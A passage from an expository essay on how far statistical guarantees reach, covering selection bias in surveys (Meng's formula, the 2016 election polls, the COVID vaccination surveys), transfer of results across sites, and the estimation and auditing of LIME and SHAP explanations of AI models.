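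## Whether the sample was drawn as the guarantee supposes

Hoeffding's bound requires random draws as well as bounded outcomes. Researchers often invite people at random, but the people then decide whether to answer. If that decision is related to the outcome, the sample average is biased, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the bias. Even a perfect random sample of one city's residents may mislead a policymaker in another city.

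### The error as a product of three numbers

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Let y be a person's outcome, and let R be 1 if the data include that person and 0 if they don't. The average of R over the population is f, the fraction sampled. The sample average is the population average of R·y divided by f, so

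error = (average of R·y − f × average of y) / f = covariance of R and y / f.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since R is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With ρ for the correlation between R and y, and σ for the standard deviation of y, this gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people were selected into the data. Linero's formula for selection bias is the same, except that it replaces R with each person's probability of inclusion.

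Meng calculates the error in the polls before the 2016 US presidential election, which he guesses together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. He multiplies the correlation between whether people respond and whom they support (ρ), the standard deviation of that support (σ), and a factor that depends on the share of voters polled, which at 1% is √(0.99/0.01), or 9.95. With ρ = 0.005 and σ = 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 0.025, so the polls are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million respondents as a random sample would report a 95% margin of 0.0006, about a fortieth of the actual error.

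Even a correlation of 0.005 can bias a poll, and a small difference in response rates is enough to produce one. Suppose half of all voters support a candidate, and 0.95% of supporters answer the polls, compared with 1.05% of other voters. Then the correlation between supporting the candidate and responding is about −0.005, and the candidate's support in the polls is 47.5%. Meng estimates a correlation of about this size for Donald Trump's supporters in a large 2016 survey.

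Under simple random sampling, the average of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), where N is the population size. For 232 million eligible voters, ρ is then typically about 0.00007, so 0.005 is some 76 times the typical value. In a town of 10,000 voters, a 1% sample with the same ρ would also give an error of 0.025, but the sample would contain only 100 people and have a standard error of 0.05, so its margin would easily cover the error. With the same ρ and sampling fraction, a larger population doesn't increase the error, but the sample grows and the reported margin becomes too narrow. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

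Data that cover most of a population can still be valuable. Meng compares a 1% survey in which 60% of people respond with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better average unless the correlation between being included and the value being averaged is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. If the records cover half the population, the factor is about 13.

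### Three surveys of vaccination

Analysts can calculate ρ only when they know the true average. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues checked three online surveys against the official count of first COVID-19 doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Whom it invited | Responses | Share of invited who took part | Error in mid-May 2021 | Random sample with a standard error that large |
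|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Random sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points | 9 people |
| Census Household Pulse | Random sample of households with a known email address or mobile number | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points | 13 people |
| Axios-Ipsos | Members of a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points | 140 people |

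The last column is (0.5/error)², which assumes a standard deviation of 0.5. Bradley and colleagues use a more careful calculation and put the Facebook survey's effective sample size below 10 in April. The 140 for Axios-Ipsos comes from a single wave, and chance may account for part of that wave's error. Axios-Ipsos's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals of the two large surveys almost always missed it.

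All three surveys used random selection at some stage, but they lost people before or after that stage. The Census Bureau had contact details for only about 81% of the households on its address list, and most of those it invited didn't answer. If 60% of adults had been vaccinated and a survey put the figure at 77%, vaccinated people would have been about 2.2 times as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. At the Facebook survey's participation rate, about 1.3% of vaccinated people and 0.6% of the others would have answered, a difference nobody would notice from the responses alone.

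Weighting for known characteristics didn't solve the problem. The Facebook survey weighted for age and gender but not for education or race. The Census survey weighted for all four and was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, its overestimate rose by one point, to two points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time.

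The errors of the large surveys also grew, from a few percentage points in January to the figures in the table by mid-May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if everyone's willingness to answer stayed the same. Vaccination depended mostly on eligibility at first and later on personal choice, which may be more closely related to whether people answer surveys. A successful check in January would therefore have given little assurance that a survey was still accurate in May.

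### What the survey's designers replied

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the Facebook survey, which they helped design and run. They agree that it overestimated vaccination, but its purpose was to detect local changes in symptoms quickly, which requires many responses and is possible even with a bias that stays the same.

They also object to using one effective sample size for every purpose. An early version of the criticism put the survey's effective sample size at 20 people, but a random sample of 20 cannot rank the 50 states by vaccination rate. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking on 27 March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

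This is a good reply for someone deciding which states need help most. The survey's ranking of states agreed poorly with the official one in March, when Bradley and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of 0.31, but the correlation reached 0.78 in May. The reply is weaker for changes over time, because the bias changed and the survey overstated how fast vaccination was rising. An error of 17 points is too large for someone deciding whether enough people in a state have been vaccinated to contain the virus.

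Reinhart and Tibshirani add that some respondents may have misreported their vaccination status. In that case ρ reflects misreporting as well as who answered. Bradley and colleagues accept this, but their effective sample size still holds because they calculate it from the total error, whatever its source.

The official count may also be wrong, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming errors of 5% and 10% in the count. A later post answering objections, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), mentions reports that the CDC may have counted too many first doses, which would make the two large surveys' true errors bigger.

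*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports similar problems in India, where the international version of the Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average. A designed survey about a tenth of its size was still off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official rates for people aged 18 to 59. The errors ranged from −10.7 to +17.8 points, and 29 were statistically significant. Seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 were too low, while at least 23 of the 26 later ones were too high. Correcting the later surveys in the direction suggested by the earlier ones would usually have made them less accurate.

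### From the study to another population

Suppose a job-training study recruits a random sample, but from a different city than the policymaker's. The two populations may differ in recorded characteristics x, such as age and schooling, which statisticians call covariate shift. People with the same x may also respond differently in the two cities, which is called conditional shift. If the outcome is a function of x and the random input ε, conditional shift means that ε is distributed differently in the two cities among people with the same x.

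Analysts usually correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to people underrepresented in the study, and assume there is no conditional shift. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) test this assumption in *Beyond Reweighting*, using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies, 65 sites and 25 hypotheses.

For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues treated one as the study and the other as the target. They used all the data from the study site but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, education and political ideology, from the target site. From these they calculated an interval for the target site's estimate and checked whether it contained the actual estimate. Too often it did not, whether the intervals assumed no difference between sites or adjusted for the recorded characteristics. This is strong evidence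 against relying on adjustment alone, because the laboratories were all trying to run the same experiment. Jin and colleagues also cite a comparison of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

### If the shift is random

Conditional shift could take any form, so no guarantee holds for the new city without an assumption about the shift. Jeong and Rothenhäusler, in *Calibrated inference* (2022), assume that the difference between the sampled and target distributions is random and favours no particular direction.

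A simplified version shows what this achieves. Suppose the target population consists of m equally common types of people, where a type covers everything that affects the outcome, recorded or not. In the study population, chance multiplies the share of each type by an independent weight with mean 1 and standard deviation c. The average outcome in the study population then differs from the target average by approximately

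(1/m) × the sum over types of (weight − 1) × (outcome − target average).

This has mean zero and standard deviation δσ, where δ = c/√m. A sample of n people adds its own sampling error, so the total standard deviation is

σ × √(1/n + δ²).

If m is 400 and c is 1, δ is 0.05. For a yes-or-no outcome with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 people, the 95% margin increases from 0.031 to 0.058. However many people the study recruits, its average is no more accurate than the average of a random sample of 400 people from the target population.

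Random shift is a linking assumption because the same δ applies to every outcome and characteristic. The analyst can therefore estimate δ from characteristics whose target averages are known, and use it for an outcome that nobody has observed in the target population. Suppose the study's averages for 20 unrelated characteristics typically differ from the census figures by 0.06 standard deviations. The square of that gap is 0.0036. Sampling 1,000 people accounts for 0.001 of it, which leaves 0.0026 for δ², so the estimate of δ is about 0.05.

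Jin and colleagues find some support for using covariate shift to limit conditional shift. On a common scale, conditional shift was often smaller than covariate shift. They show that a random-shift model predicts this pattern when some part of the data cannot shift, which here is the random assignment of treatment. Intervals that used covariate shift to limit conditional shift contained the target estimates about as often as they should. Intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift also did, but they were much wider.

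The evidence comes from laboratories that were trying to be alike. The organisers of one project, the Pipeline project, invited only laboratories where they expected the original finding to hold. Jin and colleagues warn against assuming random shift when recruitment changes deliberately, for example from university students to middle-aged people. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) reanalyses the Pipeline data and also finds that methods allowing for random shift do well where adjustment for characteristics fails. Its proposed method allows for systematic shift too, but the paper concedes that nobody can know which type of shift is the true one.

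*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) explains that intervals of this kind are valid on average over both the sampling and the shift. That average includes many shifts that didn't happen, so a policymaker with one target city may have the same complaint as the analyst with Cox's two instruments.

### If the settings are exchangeable

A policymaker with results from many places can instead assume that the places are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely. Suppose researchers have estimated a programme's effect in 19 districts, and the policymaker wants to predict what the same kind of study would find in a twentieth. If all 20 districts are exchangeable, the twentieth estimate has a 1/20 chance of being the lowest, so the lowest of the 19 existing estimates is a 95% lower bound for the new one. This requires no limit on outcomes,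 because the bound predicts one new result rather than estimating an average.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning to models that an analyst fits in one setting and uses in another. The prediction errors form a table with a row for each setting where the analyst could fit the model and a column for each setting where they could test it. With n observed settings and one new one, the table has (n + 1)n cells, excluding those where both settings are the same. The analyst has observed n(n − 1) of them.

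Let q be a number that at least 95% of the observed errors do not exceed. Even if every unobserved error were larger than q, the share of all cells at or below q would be at least

0.95 × n(n − 1) / ((n + 1)n) = 0.95 × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

Under exchangeability, the error in the new setting has the same distribution as the error in a randomly picked cell, so both have the same probability of being at most q. With 44 settings, that probability is at least 91%, and an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile contains the new error at least 81% of the time. With five settings, even the largest observed error is guaranteed to bound the new error from above with a probability of only 67%.

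Andrews and colleagues apply this to 44 groups of experimental subjects who stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a given lottery. They divide a method's error in a new group by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve there, so 1 is ideal. The 81% interval for this ratio runs from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of choice under risk, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. Within most groups, however, the flexible methods predicted slightly better.

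The difference almost disappeared when Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same lotteries. The flexible methods had trouble with new lotteries rather than new people, which fits the view that theory is most useful for cases the sample doesn't cover.

The 81% probability depends on what counts as a setting. Thirty of the 44 groups came from one paper. A policymaker who wants to know what the next paper will find has only 14 settings, and the same formula then guarantees 65%. Andrews and colleagues report that their results were qualitatively similar when they treated each paper as one setting.

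Researchers also don't choose sites at random. Andrews and colleagues cite Hunt Allcott's 2015 finding that the sites of the Opower energy-conservation experiments had characteristics related to the size of the effect. Meng's formula applies with districts in place of people. If researchers study 20 of 1,000 districts, √((1 − f)/f) is 7. A correlation of 0.1 between being studied and having a large effect makes the estimated average effect too high by 0.7 standard deviations of the effects across districts. Random selection would typically give an error of 0.22 standard deviations.

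Andrews and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the new setting's probability, relative to that of the studied ones, lies between 1/Γ and Γ. For 44 settings, the one-sided guarantee falls from 0.91 to 0.85 with Γ = 2 and to 0.59 with Γ = 5. Because the analyst doesn't know the exact ratios, they must also use the largest upper bound that any ratios within these limits would give. The analyst can't determine Γ from the studied settings' data.

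A change of policy is harder still, because the periods before and after it are not exchangeable. Andrews and colleagues suggest treating each past change as a pair, with a prediction made before it and a result observed after it. A policymaker would then need records of many such changes and a reason to think the next one is of the same kind.

### What a decision maker can check

The easiest check is to compare the sample with known population totals. In late March 2021, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the weighted Facebook sample but 39% of US adults, a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. The survey's estimate of vaccination was then off by 11 points, or a little over 0.2 standard deviations, so the education gap was large enough to serve as a warning. The gap for race was smaller, at 0.16 standard deviations, with white respondents making up 68% of the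 weighted sample and 60% of adults.

The check is useless for any characteristic the analyst has already weighted on, because weighting makes the totals match. After weighting, the Census survey matched the population on education and was still 14 points off in mid-May. A large mismatch shows that a sample is unrepresentative, but a sample can match the population on some characteristics and still be unrepresentative on others.

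A high response rate limits the error from missing people when outcomes are bounded, because a few people can change the average only slightly. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of a random sample responds, the average for the full sample could differ from the respondents' average by up to 0.99. A low rate doesn't bias the average, however, if whether people respond is unrelated to the outcome. Policymakers also need to know which stage of recruitment a rate describes, since the 50% rate for Axios-Ipsos counts only people who had already joined the panel.

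Results across sites show how well earlier predictions worked. A policymaker can ask what the estimate was at every site, how the researchers chose the sites, and how often an interval from one site contained the result at another. Sites that refused to take part are missing from this record, and the policymaker's district may resemble them.

None of these checks measures the correlation between inclusion and the outcome. Everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the correlation can't be estimated from the sample alone. Meng suggests using correlations from earlier studies whose true averages later became known, such as past elections. This requires the correlation to stay similar, but in the vaccination surveys it changed within months. Similarly, data from past sites can't show that the next site is exchangeable with them.

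A policymaker can still work out how strong the selection would have to be to reverse a decision. Suppose 30% of the treated people in a large sample found a job, and 20% of people would find one without the treatment. Ignoring noise, introducing the treatment is right unless treated people who found a job were more than 1.7 times as likely to be in the sample as those who didn't. The ratio of 2.2 in the vaccination example would reverse the decision.

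## Explanations of AI models computed from samples

When the true model is an AI model, it returns an output for every input, whereas people can decline to answer a survey. Analysts sample only because running the model on every input would take too long, a reason Yang and colleagues mention alongside lack of data.

### How LIME and SHAP use least squares

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and an applicant asks what her score depends on. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates many altered versions of her application and runs the model f on each. It then fits a line with coefficients w that minimise

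(1/m) Σ φ(zᵢ)·(f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + penalty(w).

Here z₁, …, zₘ are the altered applications, φ gives more weight to those that resemble the original, and the penalty favours simpler lines. Without the penalty, this is least squares for a population concentrated around the applicant. If the line has an intercept, its average is correct for that population, but not necessarily for all applicants. Yang and colleagues add that a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, as in ridge regression, breaks one of their two conditions, because LIME's line would then differ from the model even when the model was already a straight line.

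SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among her features (the inputs that describe her). Suppose the model uses only income and debt. Its output is 0.5 for the reference, 0.7 with the applicant's income alone, 0.6 with her debt alone, and 0.9 with both. Income raises the output by 0.2 if it is added before debt and by 0.3 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Debt's Shapley value, calculated the same way, is 0.15, and the two values add up to the gap of 0.4.

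The same numbers come from a regression. Describe each combination by a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every feature that has the applicant's value. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted least-squares fit to the outputs for all these combinations. A combination with s of the d features switched on has weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, s)·s·(d − s)),

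where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, so the fit has to be exact for the reference and for the applicant. In the example, the two remaining combinations have equal weight, and the best coefficients that add up to 0.4 are again 0.25 and 0.15.

With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses this regression, fits the regression to a sample of them.

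If the analyst draws the reference applicants from the target distribution, the constant in a SHAP explanation is the model's average output. A decision maker with a separable payoff who must adopt or reject the model everywhere needs only that constant. The Shapley values matter to the applicant or to someone who wants to change the model.

### Draws from a known distribution

An analyst who samples from a model chooses the distribution, and a computer draws independent samples from it. Many outputs, such as probabilities, are bounded by definition, so Hoeffding's bound applies without any assumption about the shape of the model. The analyst can then make the estimate more accurate by using more computing time. Estimating the average of a probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 runs, and estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 1.84 million. If the model uses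 random numbers, as a chatbot usually does, the analyst draws those as well.

The guarantee no longer holds if an analyst tries many samples and publishes the most flattering one. An outsider with the same access can guard against this by repeating the calculation with new random numbers. Agreeing on the random numbers in advance also prevents it.

### The price of a short explanation

An average is easier to estimate than an explanation selected from many candidates. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes each case by d yes-or-no features and allows an explanation to use at most k of them. The explanation must also reproduce the model's output for that case. In the paper's example, a bank charges a customer 8% interest, and the explanation attributes −3 points to her low debt and +11 points to her short credit history.

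They sample similar cases by flipping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). At σ = 0 half of the features change on average, and at σ = 1 about 27% do. Outputs lie between −1 and 1, and there are two measures of error:

- The fidelity error is the average of (explanation − output)²/4 over the similar cases.
- The relevance error covers only the similar cases for which the explanation gives the same value as for the customer. It is the average of (their output − her output)²/4. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the share of those cases in which the model's decision differs from hers.

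The relevance error is closer to what the customer wants to know, but the fidelity error is easier to work with. In every case that counts towards relevance, the explanation equals the customer's own output, so the two squared errors are the same. Any case that agrees with the customer on the k features counts, so these cases make up at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of the distribution. The relevance error is therefore at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error.

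The sample-size bound applies to explanations whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the number of runs, m, satisfies

m ≥ (k + 1)⁴/(4ε²) × [16 ln(2d) + ln(2/δ)].

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed explanation has a relevance error of at most

(1 + e^(−σ))^k × (fidelity error in the sample + ε).

For five of 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 32,400 × 88.5, or about 2.9 million runs. With 1,000 features instead of 100, the number rises only to 4.1 million, because it depends on the logarithm of d. Allowing four features instead of five cuts it to 1.4 million.

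The resulting guarantee can still be weak. At σ = 1 and k = 5 the multiplier is 4.8, so an ε of 0.1 alone contributes 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a neural network trained on credit-approval data, Koriche and colleagues found an average fidelity error of 0.107 for the best five-feature explanations. With the same ε, the guarantee would be that the relevance error is at most 0.99. They used 5,000 runs there, too few for the formula to guarantee anything. They describe the constants as conservative and report that errors in the sample reliably predict errors on new cases.

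The analyst picks an explanation after seeing the sample, so the sample must be large enough to cover every allowed explanation at once. This requirement accounts for most of the 2.9 million runs. After the analyst has chosen an explanation, a much smaller fresh sample is enough to check it. By Hoeffding's bound, 738 qualifying cases are enough to estimate its relevance error to within 0.05. At least 21% of draws qualify when k = 5 and σ = 1, so collecting these cases takes an average of at most about 3,500 draws.

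Running the model more times can't correct an explanation that has the wrong target. LIME doesn't have to reproduce the model's output for the customer, which gave it a lower fidelity error on six of the eight classification datasets in the same comparison. But its relevance error was consistently higher than for Koriche and colleagues' two methods, and they found that no amount of data made up for the mismatch.

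### How quickly Shapley values become accurate

For Shapley values there is a simple method with an explicit guarantee. The analyst draws a random reference applicant and a random order of the features, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the output. The average change over many orders estimates each Shapley value. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, every change lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's bound gives the following margins for a model with 100 features:

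| Random orders | Runs of the model | 95% margin for all 100 values together |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101,000 | ±0.129 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 million | ±0.041 |
| 100,000 | 10.1 million | ±0.013 |

Regression uses the runs more efficiently because each output helps to estimate every coefficient. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) separates the error of such estimates into a main part and a remainder that shrinks faster. For bounded outputs, the remainder becomes negligible after on the order of d·(log d)⁴ runs for KernelSHAP and d·(log d)² for Leverage SHAP, which is more likely to sample combinations with more influence on the fit. With 100 features (d = 100), these are about 45,000 and 2,100, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

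On the scale the paper treats as natural, the sum of the squared errors of all d values is then proportional to d/m. The typical error of a single value is therefore proportional to 1/√m, or on the order of 0.001 after a million runs. This is far below the ±0.041 in the table, but the constant of proportionality is unspecified, so a decision maker can't use 0.001 as a margin of error.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines regression with random sampling. The analyst fits a simpler function to some of the model's outputs, calculates that function's Shapley values, and uses sampled runs to correct for the difference between the function and the model. The number of runs required is on the order of d/(εδ) for a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Halving the failure probability therefore doubles the bound, whereas it adds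 only a little to the number of runs required under Hoeffding's bound.

The analyst needs to compute the correction from runs they did not use to fit the simpler function. If that function is linear and the analyst reuses the same runs, the correction for Shapley values is exactly zero, and the result is the Leverage SHAP estimate.

*Shapley Values* (2025) shows the estimates converging in a case small enough to check, with four features and 14 combinations between the two extremes. It also studies paired sampling, in which the analyst draws each combination together with its opposite. Pairing an order of the features with its reverse shows why this helps. If two features have a joint effect, the later one gets all the credit for it. Reversing the order gives the credit to the other feature, and averaging the two results splits it equally, as the exact Shapley values do. A single order and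 its reverse are therefore enough to get the exact values if the reference applicant is fixed and the model's joint effects never involve more than two features. With 100 features, that takes 200 runs of the model.

An analyst who can read the model's code may know that this condition holds, for example because the model is a sum of decision trees that each apply at most two tests before producing an output. A policymaker rarely has such firm knowledge about the effects of a training programme.

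### Conditions on the road

In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a regulator sets rules for self-driving cars, such as speed limits and where the cars may operate, to maximize expected net benefit.

Suppose the analyst draws a million driving conditions from the records of a dry city and estimates that the average net benefit of allowing the cars, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.05, with a margin of error below 0.003. The regulator then licenses the cars in a city where it snows on a tenth of trips. The net benefit there averages −0.6 in snow and 0.05 otherwise, so the true average is −0.015 and the licence does harm despite the small margin of error.

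This shift between populations is easier to correct than most, because the analyst can run the software on snowy inputs and draw a tenth of the sample from them. But someone must first recognize that snow should be included, and the regulator must know how often it snows.

A more serious difficulty is that the software outputs steering and speed, so the analyst has to simulate how pedestrians and other drivers react in order to estimate benefits and accidents. That simulation is also estimated from finite data, so it has the same problems described earlier. Even with a perfect simulation, a million trips would usually include no deaths if one occurs every ten million trips.

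SHAP can also depend on conditions that never occur. KernelSHAP's default method sets some features to the reference values without regard to the others, which, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, builds in assumptions that features are independent. Suppose rain and a wet road always occur together, and the probability that the car slows down is 0.8 with both and 0.2 with neither. KernelSHAP also needs the outputs for rain on a dry road and for a wet road without rain:

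- If those outputs are 1 and 0, the Shapley values are 0.8 for rain and −0.2 for the wet road.
- If they are 0 and 1, the values are reversed.

Either way, the car behaves identically in every situation it will meet. The regulator would make the same decision about both versions but get opposite explanations for why the car slows down.

### Checking an explanation from outside

The bank might refuse to let anyone run its model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study what an auditor can establish from a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations. Each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. LIME fits this description, but SHAP does not, because it is unclear which region a SHAP explanation covers.

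The auditor wants to know how many applicants received a bad explanation, meaning one whose rule is wrong for more than a chosen share of the applicants in its region. To judge an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants from the same region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, a sample of 10,000 includes a second applicant from it about 1% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling weak evidence from many regions does not solve the problem in general. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the method fails at least a third of the time unless the sample size grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions determines the difficulty of auditing.

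The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For any straight-line rule applied to a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data. For regions of that size and tolerances of 0.01, the formula in the proof requires more than 84,000 applicants, and with 30 features it requires about two billion.

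These numbers depend on the auditor's limited access. An auditor who could run the model on chosen inputs could draw 738 cases inside one region and estimate the rule's error there to within 0.05, however small the region was. The auditor would still need to know how applicants are distributed within the region, unless the explanation is only meant to hold for artificial variations of the kind Koriche and colleagues use. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a trustworthy audit needs a third party with more access to the model. They also treat passing the audit as necessary but not sufficient, because a provider can give explanations that match the model's decisions and still mislead people in other ways.

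### Explaining the world with a model

Researchers often train a model on data about people and then use SHAP or LIME to learn what affects those people's outcomes. The true model is then the real-world process that produces the outcomes, and the AI model is only an estimate of it. Suppose researchers train a model on 1,000 randomly drawn trainees to predict who finds a job. They can estimate the model's average prediction to within 0.0014 by running it a million times. But the trainees' outcomes let them estimate the population's average outcome only to within 0.043, and running the model more often doesn't reduce this error because it adds no trainees.

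Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, analyse two other common explanations in this way. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when the analyst sets one feature to the same value for everybody. Permutation feature importance measures how much worse the predictions become when the analyst shuffles one feature among people. Molnar and colleagues attribute the gap between these quantities and their counterparts in nature to bias, to variation between models trained on different samples, and to the limited number of runs. They train the model repeatedly and widen the confidence intervals to account for the variation. However, retraining can't reveal a bias that all the trained models share.

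Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested whether SHAP and LIME recover the true effects of features on outcomes. They concluded that researchers often should not infer those effects from SHAP and LIME explanations, and recommended using the explanations to suggest hypotheses for further study.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It defines the Shapley values in terms of the true average outcome for each combination of features, and uses the fitted model only to estimate them. Small errors in the fitted model have only a second-order effect on its estimates, so errors of 10% in each of two estimated inputs contribute roughly 1%. The analyst has to estimate these inputs from separate data, and the final error bound still includes a term for errors in them.

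The method also requires that combinations of features occur as often as they would if the features were independent, up to a constant factor. Rain and wet roads would fail this requirement, because real-world data contain no rain on dry roads. An analyst can run an AI model on that combination, but can't observe the real-world outcome.

When features are closely related, many models can fit the data about equally well but have different explanations. A Rashomon set contains every model whose fit is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. The two versions of the car's software would both belong to it, since they agree on all the data. A decision maker could ask for an action that works under every model in the set, rather than ask which explanation is right.

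*Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) presents a method for a business that has to decide how much to order before it knows demand. The method looks for the order that keeps costs within a target for the widest possible tolerance. For one day in June 2015, the best-fitting tree recommended ordering 32 units, while the method recommended 36.2, about 13% more. The larger order met the target for every tolerance below 0.0192 on the paper's scale of loss, and no order could meet it at 0.0192. The business still has to judge whether the Rashomon set contains a good enough description of demand, because a close fit to past data can't guarantee that.

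### What an explanation is worth

Guo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, measure the value of explanations in three ways. They start with an ideal agent who knows how the features and the true state are jointly distributed:

- The theoretic value is the gain in the agent's expected payoff from seeing a case's features, compared with knowing only how common each state is.
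- The human-complementary value is how much better the agent does with the features than with only the decisions that people made unaided.
- The behavioural value is the effect of showing explanations to real people, which researchers can measure by randomly assigning who sees them.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation. An explanation calculated from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an agent who already has both and can use them perfectly. It can help only people who don't use all the information in the features. In the setting of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the explanation is the decision maker's only source of information about the true model.

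Estimates from finite data can greatly exaggerate the theoretic value. In Guo and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Suppose half of the patients are ill and the records contain no information about which ones. The correct theoretic value is then zero. But if every record is unique and an analyst estimates the probabilities from these same patients, each record will seem to predict perfectly whether its patient is ill. The doctor then appears to earn 0.75 on average instead of 0.5.

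Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar records and estimating the probabilities on one part of the data and the payoff on another. In the example, grouping patients by the hundred would by itself cut the spurious gain from 0.25 to about 0.02, and estimating the payoff on new patients would remove the rest on average. The estimate can still be somewhat too high, because they choose the grouping that performs best on the held-out patients, subject to a limit on the gap between the two parts. Grouping also discards information, so a doctor who reads the full record might do better than the estimated maximum.

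For real chest-radiograph data, the estimated theoretic value is 0.12, about a quarter of the payoff without information on individual patients. On their own, LIME and SHAP explanations contained less information than examples of similar patients, and all three were worth far less than 0.12.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), and highlighting random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). This is good evidence that highlighting helped, but much weaker evidence that the content of LIME's explanations did. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from explanations.

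In another test, a language model replaced the human judge and had to decide whether a text classifier's training data had included toxic comments. Explanations that showed five of the classifier's internal features raised accuracy by 0.04 (interval 0.03 to 0.05). Guo and colleagues trained only one classifier of each kind. Testing more comments can narrow the interval, but they would have to train more classifiers to estimate how much the result varies between them.
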